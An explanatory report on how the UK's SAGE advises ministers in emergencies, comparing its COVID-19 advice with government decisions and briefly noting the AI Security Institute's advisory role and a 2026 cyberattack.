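# Scientific Advisers in Crises: Technical Advice and Political Decisions, from COVID-19 to AI

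## Who advises and who decides in a national emergency?

In an emergency such as an epidemic, a flood or a nuclear accident, scientists, doctors and engineers advise political leaders. They explain what is happening, what may happen next and what each possible response would probably achieve. Elected leaders then choose a response and answer to the public for it. Countries organise scientific advice in different ways. In the United Kingdom, it comes mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of experts that the government assembles for a particular crisis. SAGE advises COBR, a meeting of ministers and officials that coordinates the national response and is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in London.

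Few people outside government had heard of the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) before 2020. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its chairs stood beside the prime minister at televised briefings. Formally, the experts advise and ministers decide, but ministers said that they were "following the science", which left it unclear whether scientists or politicians were in charge. Similar arrangements are now developing for artificial intelligence (AI), where government specialists test new systems and brief heads of government on dangers that the specialists themselves describe as highly uncertain.

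### Technical questions and political decisions

A *technical question* is about what is true or what an action would do, and evidence can in principle answer it. A *political decision* is a choice between actions that involves weighing harms, costs, rights and interests, and it falls to someone the public can hold to account.

In a pandemic, how much closing schools would slow the spread of the virus is a technical question. Epidemiologists can estimate the effect from surveys of who meets whom and from earlier epidemics, even if the margin of error is wide. Whether to close schools is a political decision, because someone has to weigh preventing infections against children's education and parents' work, and data alone can't determine how much each should count.

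An AI incident can also raise both a technical question and a political decision. On 26 November 2026, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which administers British state pensions and welfare benefits, and the government took the department's online services down as a precaution. Whether the attackers used AI is a technical question. How long to keep the services offline is a political decision, since a longer shutdown may better protect claimants' records but makes life harder for people who need the services. The government answered the technical question with differing certainty on a single day. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming it.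 Downing Street kept to the first, weaker wording.

The convention of ministerial responsibility requires ministers to account to Parliament for their departments' policies, decisions and actions. A minister who acts on scientific advice is still responsible for the decision, although the convention often has weaker consequences in practice than in theory.

### From a question to a decision

Most emergencies in the UK never reach the centre of government, because local responders or a single "lead" department can handle them. For the most severe ones, the prime minister's office can activate COBR, the government's emergency committee, after consulting the lead department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. A former chief scientific adviser in government, writing in The Conversation in 2020, recalled that COBR could assemble in as little as 30 minutes. The prime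 minister or a senior minister chairs it, though officials can also meet without ministers.

Under the Cabinet Office's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE, with one exception. When a risk is growing but COBR has not yet met, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, can call a "precautionary SAGE" to look at the evidence early.

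COBR then gives SAGE a *commission*, the question that decision-makers formally put to their advisers. A commission can be very broad or quite specific, and its wording affects the answer. Advisers can simply say yes if they are asked "Would closing schools slow the virus?" They have to produce numbers and consider what would happen after the closure if the question is "By how much would closing schools for six weeks reduce hospital admissions, and what would happen when they reopened?"

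SAGE usually divides such a question among sub-groups, some of which exist before the crisis. In the pandemic example, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M), a standing group of epidemiologists and disease modellers, would estimate the effect on transmission. SPI-B, a sister group of behavioural scientists, would consider whether teenagers sent home from school would meet elsewhere. NERVTAG, a committee of specialists in new respiratory viruses, would assess the virus itself. At least one participant from each sub-group attends the relevant SAGE meetings to report its results and take back further questions.

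The main group reviews this work and combines it into a single account. Under the guidance, that account should cover how likely the different scenarios are, how far the experts agree, where they disagree and why, and what makes them uncertain. Where there is not enough evidence, SAGE participants have to use their judgement. The group aims for a consensus across disciplines. According to the former adviser in The Conversation, this means it should listen to a lone dissenter but need not heed them.

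SAGE's advice reaches ministers by several channels. Its secretariat, a team of civil servants from the Government Office for Science, turns the advice into briefs for ministers, according to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The secretariat also feeds scientific updates into the Common Recognised Information Picture, the shared briefing that everyone at COBR works from. Assessments of possible measures go to COBR's "policy cell", where officials consider them alongside legal, logistical and other advice. SAGE may note the cost and practical limits of a measure it suggests, but the Treasury is responsible for economic assessment, such as how school closures would affect national output.

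The Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE and speaks for it when ministers meet at COBR. In a health emergency, the Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior medical adviser, may act as co-chair. Whoever represents SAGE should be able to explain the full range of views in the group, including those from outside their own speciality. This is a lot to ask of one or two people, because perhaps hundreds of specialists contribute to the advice. A former adviser described the arrangement as a pyramid that reduces their knowledge to its essentials. Ministers therefore depend heavily on what the person at the top chooses to include.

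At COBR, ministers weigh scientific advice against advice on the economy, security, diplomacy and politics. *SAGE Guidance* describes it as good practice not to base a decision on one strand of advice alone, and to let evidence inform decisions without dictating them. Ministers agree a collective position, but COBR is only a meeting, and the legal powers belong to the ministers who attend it. During COVID-19, for instance, the health secretary made the lockdown regulations for England under a 1984 public health act. Health and education are devolved, so ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide on school closures for their own nations and can set up their own scientific groups.

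SAGE has no legal power and cannot, for example, close a school. If it wants new research, the relevant department has to authorise and fund the work. But SAGE has some influence over decisions because it helps set the options ministers consider. It can write "option papers" that set out possible technical solutions with their advantages and drawbacks. The former adviser in The Conversation goes further, writing that SAGE "often defines the most appropriate options".

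### Who sits on SAGE, and when it has met

SAGE has no standing membership, and attendance changes from meeting to meeting. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is responsible for appointing its members, according to the Institute for Government, and draws them from universities, research institutes and government. The lead department and the Government Office for Science should list likely participants in advance for foreseeable risks such as pandemic influenza, but the secretariat has to find them when a risk was unforeseen. The guidance calls for "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts", which is sensible but hard to achieve when a meeting has to take place within hours. In that case, the expertise normally comes from scientists who already work in government departments, and outside academics join as time permits.

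The government first used SAGE during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Before then, ministers took emergency advice directly from specialist committees or from the chief advisers, who sometimes improvised. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser created a science group for that outbreak alone.

| Period | Emergency | Type of activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Swine flu (H1N1) pandemic | Full |
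| 2010 | Volcanic ash from Eyjafjallajökull, Iceland | Full |
| 2011 | Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan | Full |
| 2013–14 | Winter flooding in the UK | Full |
| 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | Full |
| 2015 | Nepal earthquake | Full |
| 2016 | Zika virus | Precautionary |
| 2018 | Nerve agent attack in Salisbury | Full |
| 2018–19 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Precautionary |
| 2019 | Risk of dam failure at Toddbrook reservoir, England | Full |
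| 2020–22 | COVID-19 | Full |
| 2024 | Avian influenza in the United States | Precautionary |

Several of these events happened abroad. COBR can ask for advice on a foreign emergency that affects British interests, such as the safety of British nationals near a damaged reactor. Few of the activations resembled COVID-19. SAGE worked on the pandemic for two years before it stood down in February 2022, as Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid* reported later that year. The government had built SAGE for short crises, and its participants gave their time largely out of goodwill.

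### The BSE affair and the case for published advice

British rules on independent and open advice owe a great deal to an earlier failure over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that government vets identified in British cattle in 1986. A working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded in 1989 that the disease was unlikely to harm people, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and mostly left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which killed more than 170 people in Britain.

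A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that ministers had believed the risk to humans was remote, and had been so anxious to prevent a panic that they presented a provisional opinion as settled science. It did not find that they had lied. But when the link between BSE and human disease emerged, the public felt betrayed and became much less willing to trust official assurances about food.

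Phillips concluded that advisory committees should normally publish their advice with the reasons for it, and should not soften an assessment of risk for fear of alarming people. Phillips also said that departments should keep enough expertise of their own to understand and question a committee's advice, since a minister who merely adopts a committee's view has in effect handed over the decision. The government's chief scientific adviser, Robert May, had already issued guidelines in 1997 that favoured openness and early publication, and a code of practice for scientific advisory committees followed in 2001. The Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000, has a legal power to publish its advice to ministers.

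SAGE nonetheless entered the COVID-19 pandemic with a habit of secrecy. Under the guidelines then in force, the best time to publish its minutes was after an emergency had ended, and the government began to release them, with a list of participants, only in May 2020. There is a case for some delay. The former adviser writing in The Conversation argued that meetings should be private at first, and the minutes on the Salisbury attack, which involved a military nerve agent, remain classified for national security reasons. But the BSE inquiry had addressed the same instinct to manage what the public hears, and two decades later SAGE had not fully absorbed the inquiry's lesson.

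The current guidance puts more weight on openness. SAGE should publish its papers, with exemptions for national security, personal information and policy still in development. Participants from outside government should avoid taking public positions on policy but may speak freely on other matters. These rules may change again. In the covering notice, *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) Guidance* (2024), the Cabinet Office said this version made factual corrections and added some detail, and promised a full review after the relevant parts of the COVID-19 public inquiry end.

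### Advisers, regulators and agencies with their own powers

Decision-makers can ignore an adviser, but a regulator has legal authority to permit, forbid or punish, and can use it without asking a minister to agree in each case. In workplace safety, for example, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens can only give expert advice on the risks that infections pose to workers. The Health and Safety Executive, one of the bodies it supports, has inspectors who can serve a prohibition notice to stop dangerous work immediately. Some agencies can also intervene physically. When engineers feared that the dam at Toddbrook might fail in 2019, SAGE could assess the danger, but the Environment Agency has the legal power to carry out emergency measures at an unsafe reservoir in England.

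A few advisory bodies fall between advising and deciding. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advises the health secretary on vaccines, and regulations made in 2009 require the health secretary to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its recommendations are carried out in England. Its members are still advisers, but a minister cannot set aside their advice as easily as advice from SAGE.

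The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, does not have even that much legal weight as an adviser. Its staff test leading AI models before and after release. By the AI Security Institute's own description, they examine, among other things, how far a model can assist a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse and whether it could evade human control. They report their findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. In late November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, who read parts of their letter to MPs, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI has no power to block a model. Ministers ruled that out at the start, stating in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the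 AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. That was still the position in November 2026, when *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that AISI cannot even compel a company to share a model for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK also lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. The ministers whom SAGE advises can close schools by law, but on the committee's account those whom AISI advises would have to rely largely on persuading the company.

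## What did SAGE advise during COVID-19, and what did ministers do?

SAGE met 105 times about COVID-19 between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. These figures come from *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the Covid Inquiry's report on political decision-making. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the Inquiry, which has legal powers to demand evidence. Readers can use this report and SAGE's minutes to compare what advisers told ministers with what ministers then did. The table sets out four decisions by the UK government and paraphrases the question for SAGE in each case.

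| Decision | Question for SAGE | SAGE's advice | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lockdown, March 2020 | Which measures would slow the epidemic, and when should they start? | 13 March: start household isolation soon. 16 March: add distancing measures as soon as possible | Advisory measures on 16 March, compulsory lockdown on 23 March |
| Eat Out to Help Out, August 2020 | None | None before the announcement | Subsidised restaurant meals from 3 to 31 August |
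| "Circuit breaker", September 2020 | Which measures could reverse the rise in infections? | 21 September: adopt a package, with a short lockdown first on the shortlist | Milder restrictions, then regional tiers, then a four-week lockdown from 5 November |
| Omicron, December 2021 | What would happen with and without further restrictions? | 16 December: act very soon if the aim is to hold down hospital admissions | Faster booster vaccination, but no further restrictions in England |

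### The move to lockdown in March 2020

In early March 2020, ministers wanted to slow the virus rather than stop it, spreading infections over a longer period so that fewer people would need a hospital bed at once. They looked to SAGE for measures that would do this. Timing seemed to matter because some in government doubted the public would put up with restrictions for long. If restrictions began too early, people might abandon them just as the epidemic peaked. Advisers therefore recommended waiting until closer to the peak, a position they held up to 14 or 15 March and that the Inquiry considered flawed, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

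SAGE began to change its view on Friday 13 March. In the minutes of the *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020), it concluded that Britain had more cases than expected because the data reaching the modellers were five to seven days old. It advised that household isolation and distancing for elderly and vulnerable people should start "soon", provided they could be done well and equitably. The Inquiry's evidence also includes a firmer version of these minutes, which states that the country is further ahead on the epidemic curve, rather than that it "may" be, and that the measures should start "as soon as practical". A minister could have formed a rather different idea of the urgency depending on which version they read.

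By Monday, SAGE's advice was much clearer. *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020) records that SAGE had changed its advice on how quickly to act, partly because of new data on critical care capacity, and that it saw "clear evidence" for more distancing as soon as possible. Some of the prime minister's staff had been reaching the same conclusion independently. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes photographs of whiteboards in 10 Downing Street from mid-March, on which someone had written that an unrestricted epidemic would leave more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors.

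On 16 March Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked the public to avoid unnecessary contact and to work from home if they could. The government announced school closures two days later and closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March. On 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home, saying the health service would otherwise be unable to cope. SAGE also met that day, but the public could not read the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) until 29 May.

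### The doubling-time error

SAGE had underestimated how many people were infected, and the forecasts also underestimated how quickly the number was growing. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, traced changes in the official estimate of how long cases took to double. The government's early forecasts used five days. On 17 March the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, a SAGE participant, gave a new baseline of 4.3 days. Ten days later the cabinet minister Michael Gove announced that cases were doubling every three to four days.

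A small difference in doubling time compounds. If cases double every *T* days, they multiply by 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* days. In one week, they multiply by about 2.6 if the doubling time is five days and by 4 if it is three and a half. Suppose hospitals could cope with sixteen times the current number of patients, which is four doublings away. Planners who assume a five-day doubling time would think they have 20 days to prepare. If the true figure is three and a half days, they have 14, six fewer than they planned for, which is almost the whole week that people still argue about.

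Old data made matters worse. If infections double every three and a half days, figures that are five to seven days old understate current infections by a factor of 2.7 to 4. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* similarly puts the true number of cases by 13 March at several times the earlier estimate. At its meeting that day, SAGE revised the number of cases to correct for the lag, but it did not revise its estimate of how fast they were multiplying, and it still thought the country was on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak".

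Better data would have helped, but Britain had little testing capacity and no adequate system for tracking infections in the community. The modellers had to infer the growth rate from whichever cases reached hospitals and laboratories. In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, the Cardiff University sociologist Evans (2021) compared the minutes of SAGE's first 18 meetings with the government's press conferences and found that SAGE had been explicit with ministers about the limits of its knowledge. He concluded that the failure was mainly political. But he also argued that SAGE and ministers both wanted more certainty than anyone could have reached in time, and that they could not act early while they waited for it.

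Others involved give different accounts. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, said after the Inquiry reported that experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions and had "advised us to do almost nothing", according to BBC News. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said in 2020 that ministers had listened carefully to SAGE and followed its advice. He later told the Inquiry that the lockdown came about a week too late, according to BBC News' *Scientists not consulted on Eat Out to Help Out*. The Inquiry found that scientists, including Vallance, had been wrong to advise against an early lockdown, according to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*. It also found that all four UK governments had wasted February.

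The dates suggest that advisers and ministers share responsibility for the delay. Until about 13 March the advice was at fault, because ministers would have acted too late even if they had followed it exactly. From 16 March the advice was clear, but the government took another week to make distancing compulsory. Even so, SAGE's call for "additional social distancing measures" did not go as far as recommending that people be confined to their homes, and ministers could reasonably say that they were doing what SAGE had asked.

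### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry's best-known finding, from Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or approximately 23,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) words this slightly differently, describing a lockdown imposed "on or immediately after 16 March".

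The Inquiry's numbers closely match a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted a transmission model to English data on infections, hospital admissions and deaths, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). That interval means an earlier lockdown might have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 deaths. The Inquiry's summaries give only a single figure, without the range.

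Any such estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check. This one assumes that people would have cut their contacts as sharply on 16 March as they did on 23 March, although fewer had died by then and the public was probably less frightened. The calculation also stops on 1 July, and some of those who survived the spring might have caught the virus in the autumn. It takes no account of harm from the lockdown itself.

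Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, objected that scenario models are "what ifs" and "not predictions". Quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, they argued that a precise number makes blame look proven when it can't be. This is a fair criticism of how the Inquiry presented the 23,000 figure, but it does not show that the figure is too high. A critic in UnHerd (2025) went further and called the figure "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The same article cited a study in the journal *Health Economics* that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier.

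The 3% average is of little use for judging England's lockdown in March 2020, because it pools lockdowns that began at very different stages of an epidemic. A week's delay matters far more when infections are doubling every few days than when they are near a plateau. The *Health Economics* finding bears more directly on timing, but comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because governments tend to lock down early when they already fear a severe outbreak. The statistician Simon Wood's analysis is more awkward for the Inquiry. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that new fatal infections were probably already falling before 23 March. If Wood is right, voluntary distancing caused much of the fall in infections and compulsion contributed less, but the case for acting earlier would remain. Hallett herself suggests that if the advisory measures of 16 March had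 come sooner, a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

### Badly formed questions

SAGE was slow to recommend a lockdown partly because nobody had clearly asked about one. Hallett quotes John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on the modelling sub-group SPI-M, as saying that the group was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". Edmunds had not been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have.

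*Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), an Institute for Government report based on interviews with officials, scientific advisers and SAGE participants, found that questions from COBR were often poorly formed, especially in March and April 2020. One participant said COBR should send questions like one from the Salisbury poisoning, "how toxic is Novichok?" Scientists can assess the evidence on that and agree an answer. By contrast, an interviewee described a circular conversation during COVID-19 in which ministers asked what they should do and scientists asked what ministers wanted to achieve.

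SAGE could not usefully model school closures without knowing which children would go home and for how long, and ministers had not told it which options they would consider or what they most wanted to protect. The government also asked for some advice late or not at all. It was obvious from March that students would return to universities in the autumn, but the government commissioned advice on this almost too late to use it. Theresa Marteau, a member of the behavioural group SPI-B, said that the government had not consulted the group about self-isolation. Its members would have warned that the financial support was too low for people to comply.

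The Inquiry later heard similar complaints. Vallance said that ministers' questions were often too detailed for the available evidence, and SPI-M struggled with the number of requests to model very specific policies. The chair of NERVTAG, the committee on respiratory viruses, complained instead of commissions that were "too broadly specified". Departments also went directly to the sub-groups instead of through the proper channel. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the environmental modelling group, recalled requests from the Cabinet Office with "almost impossible timescales". Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, thought that a central clearing house, where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests, would have helped from the start.

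Much of this testimony comes from advisers, who have an interest in blaming any weakness in their advice on the questions they were asked. But officials told Sasse and colleagues much the same, and Edmunds was partly admitting a mistake by his own group. The government also changed the system, which suggests it recognised the problem. In the summer of 2020 the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office's new Covid-19 Taskforce began to sort and track requests, and from December the head of the taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M meetings. According to Hallett, this gave a better understanding of which policies were conceivable.

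### Eat Out to Help Out

The new process had no effect on Eat Out to Help Out, because ministers did not ask for advice on it. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced the scheme on 8 July 2020 to protect jobs by persuading people to go out and spend again. It took 50% off food and soft drinks in participating restaurants, cafes and pubs from Monday to Wednesday throughout August. MCA Insight, a trade publication for the hospitality industry, put its cost at £840 million.

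Witnesses told the Inquiry that Vallance, Whitty and SAGE had no chance to comment on the scheme before it was announced, and that nobody asked them to analyse its possible effects on health, openDemocracy reported. The Inquiry found that officials had devised the scheme "in the absence of any scientific advice". Vallance said it should have been obvious that it would increase transmission. According to a separate openDemocracy report, he also said that it "completely reversed" the previous advice to keep households apart and was highly likely to have increased deaths.

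Sunak's first defence was that scientists had already approved the reopening of hospitality, and the discount was only a small part of it. This is weak, because whether a restaurant can open with its tables spaced apart is a different technical question from what happens when the government subsidises meals to fill them. Advisers also had concerns about reopening itself. The Inquiry found that the government eased most restrictions in England on 4 July despite advice that doing so was high-risk.

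His other defence is stronger. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Sunak said that advisers had "ample opportunity" to object between the announcement and the launch, and that none did. The gap was 26 days, and SAGE's sub-groups could start work without a commission. But the sub-groups were already overloaded, and by then ministers had publicly committed to the scheme.

It is uncertain how much harm the scheme did. The economist Thiemo Fetzer at the University of Warwick compared areas where rain at mealtimes had kept diners away with areas that had stayed dry. He estimated that the scheme accounted for between 8% and 17% of new local clusters of infection while it ran. Comparing areas by rainfall helps separate the effect of the discount from everything else that changed in August, but rain can also affect how much people meet elsewhere. Sasse and colleagues described the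 size of the effect as still debated. Whatever its size, the failure was that ministers did not ask for SAGE's advice before announcing the scheme, which SAGE first heard about when the public did.

### The circuit breaker of September 2020

A few weeks later, infections were rising, ministers wanted to keep schools open, and SAGE had to say which other measures might reverse the trend. In *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), from 17 September, it estimated that each infected person was infecting between 1.1 and 1.4 others on average. An epidemic shrinks only when this reproduction number, *R*, is below 1, and SAGE thought a single measure was highly unlikely to achieve that.

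On 21 September SAGE went further, warning that infections might be doubling every seven days and that the government would need a package of measures to reverse the growth (*SAGE 58 minutes*, 2020). The shortlist began with a circuit breaker, a short lockdown to return infections to a low level. It also included advice to work from home, a ban on households mixing indoors, the closure of bars, restaurants and gyms, and online teaching at universities. Without action, SAGE expected a "very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences" (quoted in Civil Service World, *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call*).

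A circuit breaker replaces two weeks of growth in infections with two weeks of decline. Suppose that infections normally double every fortnight and halve over a fortnight of lockdown. After the lockdown there are half as many infections as at the start, and they take another two weeks to return to their starting level. The country has gained about 28 days to improve testing or prepare hospitals. If nothing else changes in that time, infections then continue to grow.

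SAGE was more certain that the country needed strong measures than it was about the effect of each one. Later that autumn it said with "high confidence" that local and national restrictions were necessary to bring *R* below 1, but the evidence for individual measures was thinner. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to SAGE documents published last night* that it was very difficult to understand the evidence from SAGE's summary. SAGE had also put the circuit breaker on a list of options to consider, which left ministers some room to choose.

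At a meeting with Johnson on 20 September, scientists including Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, urged early action, while Heneghan and other invited experts argued against a broad lockdown. McLean told the Inquiry that she did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response to the circuit-breaker proposal, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. On 22 September he adopted only one measure from the shortlist formalised the day before, the advice to work from home, and added a 10pm closing time for pubs and restaurants. In October he introduced three tiers of regional restrictions, arguing that a national lockdown would damage jobs and education in places where infections were still low.

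The public learned what SAGE had advised only on 12 October, the day Johnson announced the tiers. Infections kept rising, and on 5 November England entered a four-week lockdown, a little over six weeks after SAGE had drawn up its list. The Inquiry concluded that Johnson should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October, and that the November lockdown could then have been shorter and less severe, or might conceivably have been avoided. The Inquiry accepted that ministers may reject scientific advice, but said that they must clearly understand their reasons for doing so and the implications (passage reprinted by Owl, 2025, in *Covid Inquiry*, a post on a Devon political blog).

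Wales and Northern Ireland tried short lockdowns, with mixed results. The Welsh "firebreak" began on 23 October, 18 days after advisers had called for further restrictions. Wales still had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations between August and December. The Inquiry attributed this to failed local restrictions, the firebreak's late start and a hasty relaxation afterwards. In Northern Ireland, advisers called for six weeks of restrictions, but ministers chose four. They later let the restrictions lapse for a week, during which cases rose by 25%. Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by using strict local measures. So there was a workable alternative to a circuit breaker, and a late or brief one could easily have had disappointing results.

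Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of ministers deciding badly. They had timely advice and chose measures that SAGE had warned were unlikely to be enough. Critics can still dispute how much a circuit breaker would have achieved, and Hallett says only that it "may have been effective". But Johnson did not adopt a different plan with a good chance of bringing *R* below 1. He changed his mind repeatedly through September and October, then imposed a longer lockdown when there were many more infections.

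### Omicron and the models of December 2021

By the time the Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021, ministers had grown warier of lockdowns and most adults had received two doses of a vaccine. Omicron spread much faster than the Delta variant and partly evaded existing immunity, but it was unclear how often it would put people in hospital. On 8 December the government moved to its "Plan B" for England, which meant working from home, wider use of face masks and COVID-19 passes for some venues. Ministers then needed to know whether these measures were enough.

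Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published projections for England on 11 December. They combined two assumptions about how well Omicron escaped immunity with two about how well boosters worked. With no measures beyond Plan B, projected deaths by the end of April ranged from 24,700 to 74,800 across the four scenarios, all of which assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta. SAGE advised on 16 December that ministers would need tighter restrictions very soon if they wanted to prevent a very large wave of hospital admissions. SPI-M's scenarios spanned a wide range, and it presented them as illustrations, not forecasts.

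| England, with no restrictions beyond Plan B | Modelled peak | Approximate actual peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions per day | 3,000 to 10,000 | Under 2,500 |
| Deaths per day | 600 to 6,000 | Under 300 |

Johnson told the public on 21 December that there was not enough evidence to justify tougher measures before Christmas. He pointed to uncertainty about Omicron's severity and the effect of boosters, which the government was rushing to offer every adult. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland added restrictions after Christmas, including closing nightclubs. England did not, and the government lifted Plan B at the end of January.

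The peaks in England were below even the lowest modelled values. Total deaths were much closer to the optimistic end of the projections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported more than 30,000 deaths across the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, a longer period and a larger population than the London modellers had covered. Omicron was milder than the modellers had assumed, boosters protected people well, and many people cut back on socialising without being ordered to.

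On 18 December, before the wave peaked, Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, the co-chair of SPI-M, on Twitter why the projections had no scenario in which Omicron was milder. Analysts at JPMorgan had adjusted the London model to include milder illness and found that hospitals would face far less pressure. Medley replied that modellers generally model "what we are asked to model", and asked what decision-makers would learn from the milder scenario. To critics, this sounded as if the government had ordered alarming numbers to justify a decision it had already taken.

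Events do not fit that suspicion well, because ministers received the alarming numbers and then declined to impose the restrictions. Medley argued that modelling a scenario in which hospitals cope is of little use because it requires no decision. That makes sense for an official who has to prepare enough beds, but much less for a minister deciding whether to close businesses, for whom the chance that closure is unnecessary is a main consideration. The modellers were also not bound by their commission. According to Hallett, SPI-M's participants started much of its pandemic research themselves, and they could have added a milder variant to the set.

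Omicron therefore looks like a failure of commissioning, though the advisers who did not fill the gap share some of the fault. It is harder to say whether the decision itself was sound. The Inquiry approved of the faster booster programme but thought all four governments had taken a risk in the second half of 2021. They had known for months that a variant able to escape immunity was the greatest strategic danger, yet according to Hallett they still had no detailed contingency plans for one. She concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. When Johnson made his statement on 21 December, early hospital data from South Africa suggested it was less severe. The first large British studies to support this came out over the next two days.

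## How did "following the science" blur accountability?

When Johnson decided against new restrictions in December 2021, he told the public that the evidence was too uncertain to justify them. In the spring of 2020, ministers had talked as though the evidence settled the matter, an approach remembered as "following the science". Launching the government's coronavirus plan on 3 March, Johnson promised to do everything possible "based on the advice of our world leading scientific experts" (quoted in Evans). He later said that "at all stages, we have been guided by the science", and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, called the policy "driven by the science".

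A minister guided by science can still make the decision, but if science drives the policy, or the minister merely follows it, there seems to be nothing left to decide. In *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, the political scientist Paul Cairney (2021) found that when ministers said "the science", they in practice meant "our scientists", a small circle around Vallance and Whitty. The habit lasted well into the autumn. On 16 October 2020, a BBC radio interviewer asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, about an idea from the SAGE modeller Graham Medley, and Raab replied that he had spoken to the chief medical and scientific advisers.

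In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing the Inquiry's findings, Hallett concluded that repeating the "mantra" of "following the science" gave the false impression that the government was taking decisions solely on SAGE's advice. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that defended the SAGE model also called the mantra unhelpful, to the extent that it hid the basic distinction that balancing competing considerations is the job of elected politicians.

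### How a decision came to look like a finding

On 18 March 2020 SAGE listed the closures with the strongest support for reducing transmission: schools, leisure venues such as restaurants and bars, and indoor workplaces. Ministers soon closed schools, pubs and restaurants, but the stay-at-home order of 23 March still let people travel to work when absolutely necessary. Keeping some factories and building sites open may well have been right, given the cost of shutting them. But that reason came from outside epidemiology, whereas Johnson had presented the closure of pubs as based on scientific advice.

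Once SAGE's minutes were public, anyone could check the scientific part of such a decision, but not the rest. Nelson quotes Vallance as saying, "The science was there for everyone to see. The economic advice wasn't." Imperial College's modellers had openly stated that they did "not consider the wider social and economic costs of suppression", which they expected to be high. Someone else had to estimate those costs and weigh them against the benefits.

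The government had no economic counterpart to SAGE, so it had no equivalent minutes to publish. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that domestic policy also had nothing like the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers a single assessment of the evidence on foreign policy and national security. SAGE helped to do this for science, but no institution did it for all types of evidence together. A SAGE modeller said in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that ministers should have made it clear if they wanted the modelling groups to consider wider economic effects. The BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in* reports that Whitty defended SAGE's make-up but thought a separate mechanism was needed to better consider economic and social effects.

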